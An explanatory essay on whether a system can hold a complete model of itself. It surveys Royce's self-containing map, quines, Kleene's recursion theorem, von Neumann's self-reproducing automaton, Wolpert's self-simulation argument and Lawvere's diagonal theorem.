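# Can any system have a complete model of itself? Diagonal and regress arguments

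## What a complete self-model would be

A self-model is a part or output of a system that represents the system and that the system can use. Examples include a person's beliefs about their own habits, the arm-length data a robot's software uses when reaching for a cup, and a copy of a program's own code that the program can access. Whether a self-model can be complete is a question for logic, computer science, physics and the philosophy of mind, and writers have reached opposite answers. Fields, Glazebrook and Levin, in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (2024), argue from quantum theory that no physical system can build a complete representation of itself, and that self-representation "can at best be heuristic". Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, saw no paradox in a machine with "a model of itself complete in all detail"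 in *Matter, Mind and Models* (1965).

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Fields and colleagues have in mind a system that must find out, by its own measurements, everything its measuring apparatus can do, while Minsky has in mind a machine that can print its own full description. Much of the dispute over self-models comes from similar differences in what "complete" means.

A small example helps distinguish the meanings. Tally is an imaginary program that responds to typed questions. Its text is a list of forty instructions that it can read but not alter. It also has three bits of working memory, so its memory has eight possible contents. At any moment Tally is at one of the forty places in its list, which gives 8 × 40 = 320 possible situations. A user might ask it what its text is, what its three bits hold now, or whether it will ever stop.

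### Systems and models of them

Fields and colleagues define a system as any collection of quantities that can take different values, which physicists call degrees of freedom. A state of the system is one assignment of values to all of them. Tally's state therefore consists of its three bits and its place in the list of forty instructions. The instructions themselves never vary, so they belong to its construction rather than its state.

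The definition doesn't specify where one system ends and the next begins, which matters when the questions are about "you". Two copies of Tally on two computers share a text but can still be in different states. For language models, the programs behind chatbots, *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) lists five things that "I" could refer to in a model's output, including the weights (the numbers set during training), the single instance and the whole family of related versions. A perfect record of one instance's memory would leave out nearly everything about the family.

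*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes a definition of "model" from the International Organization for Standardization as a "physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation of a system", or of an entity, phenomenon, process or data. Minsky's older definition is more useful here because it specifies what a representation is for. An object A* is a model of A, for an observer B, to the extent that B can use A* to answer the questions about A that interest B. Without B, we couldn't tell which features of A the model should reproduce. In a self-model, one system fills all three roles. Tally is the thing represented, holds the representation, and uses it to produce answers. On this view, a model is complete or incomplete only relative to some range of questions.

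Most self-models in use are far from complete for the questions one might ask of them. In *The Quine Test*, Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026) had ten language models write descriptions of themselves. They placed each description in the instructions of other models and measured how closely those models' choices on 110 two-way questions matched the writer's. On their scale, two runs of the same model score 0.979 and unrelated models about 0.89. On average, the self-descriptions did not raise the score. A bare list of the writer's answers to the same 110 questions raised it to between 0.955 and 0.960, so the other models could follow a specification when they had one. Babu and colleagues note that a failed reconstruction does not by itself make a description inaccurate, since a true description may settle very few of the choices.

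### Programs, functions and formal systems

Many arguments about completeness rest on a few ideas from the theory of computation. A program is a finite text, and any finite text can be turned into a number by writing its characters in binary, putting a 1 in front, and reading the result as a single binary numeral. Logicians call this number the program's code number, or index. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) treats a present-day AI agent this way, since a trained network and the code that runs it together form one finite binary string. Because programs accept numbers as input, a program can take any program's text as data, including its own.

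A program that accepts a number and returns a number computes a function, and φₑ(x) usually denotes the output of the program with code number e on input x. A function that may have no output for some inputs, because the program runs forever, is *partial*. A partial function that has an output for every input is *total*. For example, Moser and colleagues study automated reviewers that accept or reject a proposed change to an AI agent. The reviewer has to be total, since it must always return a verdict, while the agent under review may never finish. Every computable function has infinitely many code numbers (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Recursive Functions*, 2020), because anyone can pad a program with steps that add a number and then subtract it, which changes the program's text but not its output.

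One program can also run all the others. Given a code number e and an input x, a *universal machine* does whatever program e does on x, including running forever if e does. A program that contains a universal machine and has access to its own text can simulate itself or, as Minsky puts it, calculate what it would do under some hypothetical circumstance. Tally is too small to do this, so the arguments about computation concern a larger Tally with the same sort of text and unlimited memory.

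A *formal system* is a set of axioms and rules of inference for which a mechanical procedure can check whether any given sequence of formulas is a proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* defines a system as *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and *complete* if it proves one or the other for every statement in its language. This sense of "complete" applies to theories and has no direct bearing on whether a self-model leaves anything out. A system is *sound* if it proves only truths. A sound system is also consistent, because a statement and its negation can't both be true.

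### Five meanings of "complete"

| Term | What the self-model must supply | A question for Tally |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete description | The system's whole program or construction plan | What is your text? |
| Complete record of state | Every detail of the system's present condition, including the record itself | What do your bits hold, and where in the list are you? |
| Complete self-prediction | The right answer, in advance, to every question about the system's future behaviour | Will you ever stop? |
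| Complete self-knowledge | Every truth about the system, including truths about what it knows | Is there any truth about you that you cannot report? |
| Proof of one's own soundness | A demonstration, by the system's own methods, that those methods never lead to falsehood | Can your rules ever produce a false answer? |

Tally has a complete description of itself. It can read its store, and one of its forty instructions copies the whole store to the screen. Even a program without such a store can print its own text, and is then called a quine. In *Machine Self-Reference*, the computer scientist John Case imagines a robot with a transparent front that faces a mirror, reads its own program in the reflection and copies it onto a board. The robot can then use the copy in any computation its builders choose. Fenner (2024), in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*, describes a very simple use,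 a program that accepts its own text as input and rejects every other text.

A system can hold a description of itself without having discovered it. The physicist Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, argues that any deterministic system capable of universal computation can represent a complete theory of itself, but calls obtaining that theory "an altogether different issue". Calude, Campbell and colleagues, in *Strong Determinism vs. Computability*, call a self-description "passive" if an outside agent supplies it and "active" if the system obtains it by inspecting itself. A finite system can contain a passive self-description, but in general it cannot obtain an active one. Tally's self-description is passive because it came from the programmer.

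The program text does not determine Tally's present state, since the same forty instructions are compatible with all 320 situations. A full report of Tally's state at some moment, such as "bits 101, instruction 17", is likewise compatible with any number of other programs. Minsky thought that a machine with enough memory could examine every detail of an earlier state from a recording, but that no machine could analyse each of its steps as it took them, "for it would never get past the first step". Tally has too little memory even for the recording, because it has three bits and singling out one of 320 situations takes nine.

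Tally also cannot use its text to work out whether it will stop, even though only the instructions and the current state determine what happens once the user has finished typing. An outsider with pencil and paper could find the answer by following the instructions for 320 steps. If Tally has not stopped by then, it has been in the same situation twice and will loop forever. Tally's own three bits cannot hold a count that high. The programmer could work out the answer and write it into the text, but that would answer only one of a great many questions. More memory would remove this obstacle but expose a deeper one, the halting problem. No program can decide correctly, for every program and input, whether the run will end. Svozil accordingly distinguishes determinism from predictability and warns that a complete self-representation is "no entitlement to omniscience".

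Even with a perfect table of its future answers, Tally might still be unable to tell which program text is its own, because infinitely many programs give those same answers.

Complete self-knowledge requires more than a description, a record and a prediction combined. It would have to include every truth about Tally, including who wrote it, how many copies exist and what the user thinks of it, as well as its text, state and future. Because Tally is such a simple program, we have to stipulate what counts as knowledge for it. We will say that Tally knows a statement if the statement is true and Tally reliably answers yes to it. Then, whenever Tally knows something, the fact that it knows it is another truth about Tally that complete self-knowledge has to include.

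For soundness, a complete self-model needs a proof as well as a correct answer. Suppose a system called Tally answers questions in arithmetic by applying a fixed set of rules that are in fact sound. Tally can print its rules without error, and it can print the true sentence "my rules never produce a falsehood", but neither printout proves that the rules are sound. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system that contains a certain amount of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. It therefore cannot prove its own soundness, because that would also prove its consistency.

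Fenner describes the soundness of the standard systems of arithmetic and set theory as "almost universally believed (but unprovable!)", which is right only for proofs inside those systems. The theorem leaves room for conclusive arguments from outside, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and mathematicians have them for many theories. A proof from inside would be worth little anyway, because an inconsistent system proves every statement in its language, including any statement of its own consistency.

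A regress argument holds that a task is impossible because each step requires another step of the same kind. It also needs a separate reason why the steps must end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* points out that the natural numbers also go on forever, and few people find that worrying. A diagonal argument, which involves no endless task, starts from a list. In the general form given in Yanofsky's *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*, one applies each item on the list to itself and changes every result, which produces an item that differs from everything on the list.

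## The map that must contain a map of itself

The best-known regress argument about self-models grew out of an example by the American philosopher Josiah Royce, who did not use it to prove anything impossible. In *The One, the Many, and the Infinite* (1899), Royce imagined levelling a patch of English ground and drawing on it an exact map of England, with a separate detail for every detail of the country down to the smallest. Because the map is exact and is itself one of the markings on English soil, it has to contain a smaller map of itself, which has to contain a still smaller one, and so on without limit. If any of these maps had no map inside it, the original would not be exact.

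### What Royce used the map for

Royce admitted that nobody could make such a map. He was replying to F. H. Bradley, a British philosopher who dismissed space, time and the self as appearance because trying to think them through led to endless series. Royce thought an endless series could be orderly. The plan of drawing an exact map of England inside England determines what every map in the series looks like, much as the rule "double it" determines every even number. If we learned from a reliable source that a perfect map existed, we would have to accept that infinitely many maps existed, and nobody would need to have drawn them one after another.

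The mathematician Richard Dedekind had already turned this idea into a definition. A collection is infinite if one can pair all its members one to one with the members of only a part of it. The whole numbers are infinite by this definition, since 1 pairs with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on, which uses only the even numbers. A collection of ten things is not infinite, because any smaller part has at most nine. Dedekind's own example was the world of his thoughts, in which each thought pairs with the further thought that it can be an object of his thinking.

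Royce saw this as the outline of a completed self, although he denied that human minds have that structure from one moment to the next. He also believed in an infinite mind whose thoughts all match their objects, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Josiah Royce* (2004) describes as an Absolute Knower. He used the map to illustrate how such a mind could contain a perfect image of itself, but the map doesn't show that the mind exists. Pairing shows at most that an infinite system can mirror itself without contradiction, and Royce conceded that a system of dead matter could have the same structure.

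Jorge Luis Borges later condensed Royce's map to a few sentences, in an essay excerpted as *Jorge Luis Borges on fiction and reality*, and asked why it disturbs us. He answered that if characters in a story can be readers of that story, we who read it may be fictitious too. Readers sometimes confuse Royce's map with the one in Borges's *Of Exactitude in Science*, which is as large as the empire it depicts. That map is too big to be useful, and later generations leave it to rot, but nothing in the story requires it to contain a copy of itself.

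Alfred Korzybski, the engineer known for the phrase "the map is not the territory", came closer to an impossibility claim. In 1933 he wrote that *if* a map could be ideally correct, it would include a map of the map, endlessly. *Maps, Territory, and Self-Reflexivity*, a map historian's essay on the blog Mapping as Process, notes that this wording implies no real map is ideally correct, even though Korzybski also wanted to call maps "self-reflexive". His populariser S. I. Hayakawa later changed the claim to say that people *can* go on making maps of maps indefinitely. This claim is much weaker because Hayakawa's maps can lie on separate sheets and the mapmaker can stop at any time, whereas Royce's must all be on English soil together.

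### The impossibility argument

The argument that people now tend to associate with the map runs as follows.

1. A complete model of a system represents every part of that system.
2. A self-model is itself a part of the system.
3. So a complete self-model contains a model of itself, which contains a further model, and so on without end.
4. No finite system has infinitely many parts.
5. So no finite system contains a complete model of itself.

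Whether premise 2 holds depends on where the model is. Peters (2008), in *Resemblance Made Absolutely Exact*, points out that a map of Paris has no place on it for the map itself when it is in Iowa City, but does when a visitor is holding it in Paris. A self-model can also be an output, like the text that Tally, the forty-instruction program, prints on a screen. The screen is not one of the forty instructions, so a printout of all forty can be complete without mentioning the screen.

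Premise 1 is true of Royce's map because he required it to register every marking on the ground. That makes it a complete record of state, which has more to cover than a complete description. Premise 4 is true if the system has a finite number of smallest parts, but a country with a finite area still has infinitely many parts if its surface is continuous. Even if premises 1, 2 and 4 are true, step 3 needs a further assumption, which is easier to find after looking at a case where the endless series does occur.

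### An endless nest of maps on continuous ground

Charles Sanders Peirce, the American logician, described such a case in a lecture passage printed as *Degenerate Thirdness*. His map lies on the soil of the country it represents and is so detailed that, with enough magnification, it would show every speck on every grain of sand. The map therefore contains a map of itself, which contains another, and so on, and a point lies inside all of them. That point sits exactly on the spot it represents, which makes it what mathematicians call a fixed point, a value that a function leaves unchanged.

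For a numerical example, take a country 1,000 km wide and a map of it at a scale of 1:1000. The map is 1 km wide, and its left edge is 300 km from the country's left border. Looking only at distances from left to right, a place *x* km from the border appears on the map at 300 + *x*/1000 km. The self-representing point is where these two positions coincide:

*x* = 300 + *x*/1000, so *x* = 300/0.999 ≈ 300.3003 km.

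There is only one such point. If there were two, each would coincide with its image on the map, so the images would be as far apart as the points. But the map's scale puts the images a thousand times closer together.

We can check that the nest involves no contradiction by working out what to draw at each spot. The spot at 300.2 km represents the place at 200 km, which is ordinary ground, so we draw whatever is there. The spot at 300.3002 km represents the spot at 300.2 km, so we draw the same thing again, smaller. Every spot on the map leads back to ordinary ground in a finite number of steps, except the fixed point. The fixed point represents itself, so we can draw it in any colour.

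Peirce compared this point to pure self-consciousness, since it represents itself, to itself, and nothing else. He added that it is only a point on a continuous map, not a complete representation. Peirce also allowed his map to distort the provinces to any extent, and a map that stretches some regions enough can have several self-representing points. A constant scale rules this out. Peirce said that the idea was neither his nor Royce's and that he had used it thirty years earlier, which undercuts Korzybski's claim that Royce discovered it. Peters compares Peirce's point to the "You are here" dot on a public map.

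### The same nest in ink and stone

Real maps have a smallest possible mark. Suppose the ink on the 1:1000 map can't make a dot smaller than 0.1 mm.

| Image | Width | Left edge, km from border | Dots across |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The map | 1 km | 300 | 10,000,000 |
| The map's image of itself | 1 m | 300.3 | 10,000 |
| The image inside that | 1 mm | 300.3003 | 10 |
| The next image | 0.001 mm | 300.3003003 | none |

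The nested maps disappear after three levels, and they stop being exact well before that. The one-metre image has only one dot for every thousand dots across the map, so it can't show them all separately.

Bourton-on-the-Water in the Cotswolds has a similar example. Local craftsmen built a limestone model of the village at a scale of 1:9, and Historic England's *Model village to rear of The Old New Inn* (2013) records that it includes a model of itself at one-ninth of that scale. That second model contains a third, according to The Paris Review's *The Model Village Preservation Society* (2017). If each step divides sizes by nine, a two-metre door is 22 cm high in the first model, 2.5 cm in the second and 2.7 mm in the third. A fourth model would need a door 0.3 mm high. The model still serves visitors well, because hardly any question they might ask depends on the missing levels.

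### When a regress is vicious

According to Wieland's *Infinite Regress Arguments*, an endless series can show either that a universal claim is false or that a proposed solution never solves its problem. The map regress can be used to argue for either conclusion, but each argument needs support from outside the regress.

A regress refutes a universal claim only if the series can't go on forever, so the natural numbers trouble few people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts them with a regress of the same structure, in which every event has an earlier cause. Endless past events are harder to accept, because there is good evidence that past time is finite and some reason to think that changes can't happen in arbitrarily short times. Royce's nest of maps is likewise harmless on a continuous surface but impossible on one with a finite number of grains, and physicists have to determine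 which kind of surface we have.

Whether an infinite regress stops a solution from working depends on which items in the series rely on which others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a bag of sugar. Anne borrows it from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi, and so on forever. Since everyone borrowed the sugar from someone else, it seems to come from nowhere. Some philosophers reply that the next lender explains where each person's sugar came from, and that the series was never meant to explain why there is any sugar at all.

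The nested maps avoid this dispute because the copying goes in the opposite direction, with each inner map copying the one around it and the outermost copying the ground. A cartographer who works inwards always knows what to draw next, and after three rounds the unfinished patch is a thousandth of a millimetre wide. The regress would be vicious if the cartographer had to finish each inner map before starting the one around it, because then no map could ever be started.

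### Why a part needs no separate picture

Step 3 depends on the unstated assumption that each part of the system needs its own separate picture. Royce makes this assumption explicit in his definition of an exactly self-representing system, in which every element has an image within the system, different elements have different images, and at least one element is not an image of anything.

Any system that meets these conditions must have infinitely many parts. A hill outside the map is not an image of anything, but it has an image on the map, that image has its own image, and so on. If two items in this series were the same, the things they depict would also have to be the same, because different things have different images. Repeating this step back along the series would eventually make the hill an image of something, which it isn't. The series therefore never repeats, so a system with finitely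 many parts can't contain it.

Royce pointed out that the infinity need not follow unless all the conditions hold. If one image may stand for many elements, the series can stop, as it does on any ordinary map. He thought such a map failed its original purpose, but one sign can stand for many things without losing any of them. His example was the word "prime", which covers every prime number, and anyone who knows the definition can work out which numbers those are. If instead every element may serve as an image, a finite system can represent itself exactly. In a system of four elements, *b* can stand for *a*, *c* for *b*, *d* for *c*, and *a* for *d*. Royce set these cases aside because he thought they did not help explain how thought relates to reality, but they are the cases that matter for whether a finite system can have a complete self-model.

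For example, a shop owner's inventory might list twelve chairs, three lamps and "one inventory, namely this sheet". The last line covers every line on the sheet, including itself, without copying any of them. Someone who hears the list read over the telephone learns every word of it but not what the handwriting looks like, so the sheet completely describes its own text but not its physical state.

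One might object that the last line only points at the sheet and doesn't model it. This objection has force only where consulting the thing itself is as hard as answering the question without a model. A joke of Lewis Carroll's, which Peters quotes, gives such a case. Farmers object that a map on the scale of a mile to the mile would shut out the sunlight, so the people use the country itself as its own map, and it does "nearly as well". A traveller who wants to know what lies over the next hill gains nothing from using the country as a map. But Tally can read its forty instructions at any time, so they can serve as their own representation. Quines don't need even that access, because they use one piece of text in two ways.

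According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peirce's influence eventually led Royce to stop treating a true idea as a plain copy of its object. He came to think that representing something involves selecting and interpreting. The view he gave up was the one that had made the separate pictures seem necessary.

Some kinds of complete self-model remain impossible even if we give up separate pictures. Tally's three bits still can't record which of its 320 situations it is in, because three bits can distinguish only eight. This limit doesn't depend on a regress.

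## Programs that contain their own full description

A program that prints its own text seems to face the same difficulty as Royce's map. In Python, the instruction `print('hello')` displays "hello". To make the program print itself, we could replace "hello" with the text of the whole program. But the program is then longer than the text we put in, so we have to replace that text too, and so on, because a program that only quotes a text is always longer than what it quotes.

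### A quine, line by line

A quine gets round this by storing a shorter text and using it twice. This two-line example comes from the University of Waterloo's *Recursion Theorem*, a set of lecture notes:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores everything between the outer quotation marks under the name `s`. In the stored text, `\n` is a line break, `%r` is a gap that Python can fill with a text in quotation marks, and `%%` becomes a single `%` when Python fills the gap.

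In the second line, `s % s` fills the gap in `s` with `s` itself, and `print` displays the result. The output is `s = ` followed by the stored text in quotation marks, then `print(s % s)` on a new line, which matches the whole program character for character.

The program uses the stored text twice, once as instructions for arranging the output and once as data to put in the gap. The stored text takes up only 21 of the program's 40 characters, so the program does not contain a full-length copy of itself. The same trick works in English. Anyone who follows this instruction will write out the instruction itself: Write down the following, then write it again in quotation marks: "Write down the following, then write it again in quotation marks:"

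### Kleene's recursion theorem

In 1938 the American logician Stephen Kleene proved that a program can use its own text in any computation, not just print it. According to Moschovakis, in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, Kleene stated and proved the theorem in the last two lines of a section.

Let Q(x, y) be any computable function of two inputs. Then there is a program with code number *e* such that, for every input *y*,

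φₑ(y) = Q(e, y).

Here Q is the computation we want to run on a program text *x* and an ordinary input *y*. The theorem guarantees that some program runs this computation with its own text in place of *x*. If Q(x, y) is *x*, the program is a quine. If Q(x, y) is *y* plus the length of *x*, the program adds its own length to whatever number the user types.

The proof needs one operation, S, which fixes a program's first input in advance. Given a two-input program *z* and a value *v*, S(z, v) is the code number of a one-input program that does on input *y* what *z* does on inputs *v* and *y*. Computing S only requires adding a line at the top of *z* that sets the first input to *v*. With S, the proof in York University's *The Kleene Recursion Theorem* takes three steps.

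1. Write a program that accepts *z* and *y*, works out S(z, z), and then computes Q(S(z, z), y). Call its code number *a*, so that φₐ(z, y) = Q(S(z, z), y).
2. Let *e* = S(a, a). This is program *a* with its own code number fixed as its first input.
3. By the definition of S, φₑ(y) = φₐ(a, y). By step 1, with *a* in place of *z*, this equals Q(S(a, a), y), which is Q(e, y).

Program *a* corresponds to the stored text in the quine. It has a gap for a program text, and S(a, a) fills that gap with *a* itself, just as `s % s` fills the gap in `s` with `s`.

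The Waterloo notes reach the same result by joining machines together, which makes it easier to see where the text comes from. The first machine only prints a description of the machines that come after it. The second reads this printout and reconstructs the first machine's description from it, which is easy because the first machine only prints a fixed text. It adds that description to the printout, which now covers the entire program, and passes it to a third machine that does the intended job. The program therefore computes its own text during the first part of its run. As Fenner stresses, no program starts out with that text in memory.

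The theorem guarantees that a suitable program exists, but a particular program may not already have its own text available. Moser and colleagues use the theorem to construct difficult cases for automated reviewers of AI agents. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) found no evidence that current language models have complete access to themselves.

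### Von Neumann's builder and Case's mirror

The mathematician John von Neumann worked on a physical version of the problem in the late 1940s. Machines usually make things simpler than themselves, while living organisms have offspring as complex as they are. Zhang and colleagues quote his view that machines with fewer than some minimum number of parts can only make simpler machines, but those above the minimum can make machines of equal or greater complexity.

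Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton consists of a machine and a tape. The machine has a builder that constructs whatever a tape describes, a copier that duplicates any tape, and a controller that runs them in turn. The tape describes the builder, the copier and the controller, but not itself. The builder first follows the tape to make a new machine. The copier then duplicates the tape, mark by mark, and the controller attaches the duplicate to the new machine. The new machine now has the same parts and the same tape as the original.

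The copier can duplicate the marks on the tape without interpreting them, so the tape doesn't have to include a description of itself, which would bring back the map regress. Cells treat DNA in a similar way, reading it to make proteins and copying it when they divide.

| Construction | Stored text | Use as instructions | Use as data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quine | `s` | Sets the layout of the output | Fills the gap |
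| Recursion theorem | Program *a* | The computer runs it | It is its own first input |
| Von Neumann's automaton | The tape | The builder follows it | The copier duplicates it |

John Case's robot, which reads its program in a mirror and copies it onto a board, was also a response to the regress. In *Machine Self-Reference And The Theater Of Consciousness*, Case sets out the regress argument against a machine containing a complete model of itself, and appears to accept it. But he says a machine could make such a model outside itself, by self-replication or with mirrors. In *Machine Self-Reference*, he describes the result as complete "low level" self-knowledge without a regress.

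Case concedes more than he needs to, because the copy doesn't have to be outside the computer. A program built by Kleene's method ends up with its full text in its own working memory. There is no regress because the text doesn't have to describe the contents of the memory, just as Tally's printout didn't have to describe what was on the screen.

One advantage of the mirror is that the reflection changes when someone alters the robot's program, so the robot can find out what its program is by looking. A quine's output is correct only because the programmer got the stored text right. If someone adds a third line to the Python quine, the program will still print the original two, because its stored text is now out of date.

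### A computer that simulates its own universe

In *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, David Wolpert (2024) applied the recursion theorem to the question of whether a computer could simulate the whole universe it belongs to, including itself.

He divides a universe into a computer and its surroundings. Time passes in separate ticks, the laws are deterministic, the surroundings have a finite number of possible states, and the computer can add memory whenever it needs more. His proof then requires two main assumptions:

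- The laws are computable, so a program could work out the state of the universe at any tick from its initial state. Wolpert calls this the physical Church–Turing thesis.
- The computer can run any program, starting with only the program loaded and getting its data from the surroundings. This is a strong form of what he calls the reverse physical Church–Turing thesis.

These assumptions seem to contradict each other. The computer would have to simulate itself and everything else at once, so it would apparently have to be more powerful than it is. The simulation would have to include a computer running its own simulation, and so on. Wolpert compares this suspicion to old arguments that no physical system could copy itself without destroying itself, and von Neumann's design refuted those arguments.

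The recursion theorem removes the contradiction. For a fixed tick *t*, let Q(x, w) be the state of the whole universe at *t* if the computer starts with program *x* and the surroundings start in state *w*. Q is computable because the laws are, so by the recursion theorem there is a program *e* with φₑ(w) = Q(e, w). If the computer starts with *e*, then whatever state the surroundings start in, it will eventually stop and output the state of the universe at *t*, including the computer's own state.

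This is Wolpert's self-simulation lemma. Another program can compute *e* from the laws and *t*, but each choice of *t* requires a different *e*, because *t* is built into Q.

The computer always finishes its answer after tick *t*. If it had finished by then, its memory at tick *t* would consist of its output, because a computer that has finished no longer changes. That output describes both the surroundings and the computer's memory at tick *t*, so the memory would have to contain a description of itself plus something more, which would make it longer than itself. The only exception is a universe whose surroundings have just one possible state, because describing them adds nothing to the output.

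The computer can succeed later. Suppose, for example, that *t* is 100. The computer copies the initial state of its surroundings into memory, cuts itself off from them, and then only counts. At tick 100 its memory holds the target number, the copy and a counter that has reached 100. It then records the few other internal settings it had at that tick, and uses the copy to calculate and record the surroundings' state at the same tick. Its memory now describes everything as it was at tick 100, including the computer.

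Wolpert regards this as a mild form of cheating, since the computer does not start simulating until tick 100. In a more elaborate version, the computer calculates throughout. It finishes describing one moment at a later moment, then describes that later moment, and so on, so it covers only some of the ticks. In both versions the computer describes its past, even though Wolpert presents the lemma as being about simulating the future.

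*Diagonalizing Through the ω-Chain* (2026) gives a similar result for machines with a fixed time limit. Simulating a machine takes more steps than running it, so such a machine cannot simulate itself within its own limit. The paper treats this as a case of a general diagonal theorem by the mathematician William Lawvere.

Wolpert concludes, in this paper and in the journal version, *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (2025), that we might be living in a simulation that we are running. He acknowledges that cosmology could rule out the kind of computer his argument needs, and asks whether quantum mechanics might too, because its no-cloning theorem forbids copying an unknown quantum state. The lemma establishes only that a universe can meet both assumptions without contradiction.

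Wolpert uses Rice's theorem to show that several questions about self-simulation in universes are undecidable. The theorem is that if some computable functions have a property and others lack it, no program can decide, for every program text, whether the function it computes has that property. The theorem applies to universes because a program can encode a universe's laws, and Wolpert this time allows the surroundings infinitely many states. No program can decide in every case whether a universe contains a computer that can run any program, or whether the universe can simulate itself. Even among universes that can simulate themselves, no program can decide in every case whether a given way of choosing the simulation program works up to some tick but fails at a later one.

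Wolpert infers that we can never rule out that our own universe contains a self-simulation that has been accurate so far but will later go wrong. This is a stronger conclusion than Rice's theorem supports. The theorem rules out a single method that works for all universes, but a proof about one particular universe might still be possible. Wolpert's lemma gives one way to show that certain universes can simulate themselves.

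### What a program can't read off its text

The text a quine prints doesn't depend on how far the program has run, so it can't serve as a record of the program's present state. Wolpert's computer does obtain a full record of a state, but only an earlier one.

Having its own text doesn't necessarily let a program predict what it will do, either. Fenner asks his students what happens to a program whose only instruction is to run itself on the input it receives. When built by Kleene's method, the program obtains its own text and starts to simulate it. The simulated program does the same, and so on, so no level ever produces an answer.

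A program can also have its own full text without being able to work out what that text does. Suppose an analyser could read the text of any program and, if that program always gives a verdict and accepts only a finite number of inputs, return a number at least as large as the number it accepts. Fenner uses the recursion theorem to build a program that obtains its own text, gives it to the analyser and receives some number *n*. The program then accepts every input of up to *n* characters and rejects all others. There is at least one input of each length from 0 to *n*, so it accepts at least *n* + 1 inputs, and the analyser is wrong even though it had every instruction. No general method can therefore calculate such a number from a program's text.

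Some kinds of encryption let a computer calculate with data that remain encrypted. Wolpert gives the example of people who run a perfectly accurate simulation of themselves in this form and then lose the key. The simulation would still be correct, but they would need an enormous amount of computation to read it.

### Whether having the text is self-knowledge

Someone could accept all this and still deny that a program knows itself because it has its own text, just as a person could recite their entire genome without learning whether they are shy. Fenner, however, thinks the recursion theorem shows that machines "actually can be made self-aware", contrary to the naive objection that only humans are.

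Case replies that his robot can do more than recite, since its use of the copy "could have been anything algorithmic". The robot could count its instructions, compare today's copy with last week's to check for tampering, or try out its program on an imagined situation before acting. Case also reports his student Jim Royer's finding that programmers can't construct self-reference from the instruction "if this, do that, otherwise do something else" alone, or the reverse, but with both they can construct every way of controlling a program's steps.

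This reply works against the complaint that the text is idle, but less well against the complaint about shyness, as Case's own qualification "low level" suggests. The robot knows its instructions, but whether it can work out its general habits from them depends on the habit and on how much computing it can do.

The reply also doesn't explain how the robot knows that the text is its own. Suppose two robots with identical programs face each other instead of mirrors. Each copies down the other's program, so the text also describes its own program correctly. If only one robot has a failing battery, neither can tell from the text whether it is that robot. Ismael and Pollock, in *So You Think You Exist?*, argue that people think of themselves through a mental "I" that picks them out without describing them, and that any sophisticated general-purpose thinker needs something like it. On this view,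 adding more detail to the text would not help the robots. But Ismael and Pollock explain the "I" by its role in thinking, which suggests that engineers could build it in, perhaps by linking the robot's word for itself directly to its own sensors and motors.

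## The diagonal argument in its general form

A three-row table is enough to show how a diagonal argument works. Suppose a device has three states, and in each state it can answer the same yes-or-no question about any of the three, such as whether that state drains the battery. Its answers may depend on which state it is in, and some may be wrong.

| | About state 1 | About state 2 | About state 3 |
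| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In state 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| In state 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| In state 3 | no | yes | **no** |

The diagonal, in bold, contains the answers the device gives about the state it is in: yes, yes, no. Reversing each answer gives no, no, yes. This pattern differs from the first row in its answer about state 1, from the second row in its answer about state 2, and from the third row in its answer about state 3. The device therefore has no state in which it answers no, no, yes.

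Adding a fourth state in which the device does give those answers about the first three would not solve the problem. The device would then also have to answer about the fourth state, and reversing the longer diagonal would produce a pattern of four answers that no row contains. Higuchi (2025) points out in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* that enlarging the table never helps, because each new row adds a diagonal entry to reverse.

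With only three states, we could have found the gap by counting. Three yes/no answers can form 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patterns, but the device has only three rows. The diagonal argument also works when there are infinitely many states.

### Cantor's theorem

Georg Cantor proved that every set has more subsets than members. A subset of the device's states can be written as a row of answers, with yes for the states in the subset and no for the others. Suppose someone assigns a subset to each member of a set. The members that don't belong to their own assigned subset form a subset that differs from every assigned one, just as the reversed diagonal differs from every row. Roberts (2021), in *Substructural fixed-point theorems and the diagonal argument*, notes that Cantor first worked with infinite sequences of two symbols, *m* and *w*, and that the proof depends on being able to swap them.

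Even an infinite system can't have a separate state for every property of its states, though it can contain a separate image of each of its parts, as in Royce's map of England.

### Lawvere's theorem

Several famous proofs in logic resemble Cantor's, and William Lawvere derived them from a single theorem in his 1969 paper *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories*. In a new commentary published with the paper's reprint, Lawvere (2006) recalls that the aim was to "demystify" the results of Gödel and Tarski. Lawvere stated the theorem for categories, which consist of objects and specified maps between them. Yanofsky restates it for ordinary sets and functions.

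Let T be the set of a system's states and Y the set of answers it can give. Let f(s, t) be the answer about state *s* that the system gives in state *t*. Then f(·, t), with the dot marking the place for *s*, is the whole row for *t*. The theorem is that if every function from T to Y appears as f(·, t) for some *t* in T, then every function from Y to Y has a fixed point. The proof takes four lines:

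1. Let α be any function from Y to Y, and define g(s) = α(f(s, s)).
2. Since g is a function from T to Y, some state *t* has g as its row, so g(s) = f(s, t) for every *s*.
3. In particular, g(t) = f(t, t).
4. By the definition in line 1, g(t) = α(f(t, t)). So α(f(t, t)) = f(t, t), and f(t, t) is a fixed point of α.

In *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler*, Abramsky and Zvesper (2010) trace the result to g having two descriptions. Line 1 describes g by a rule, line 2 describes it by its row, and the two must agree when *s* is *t*.

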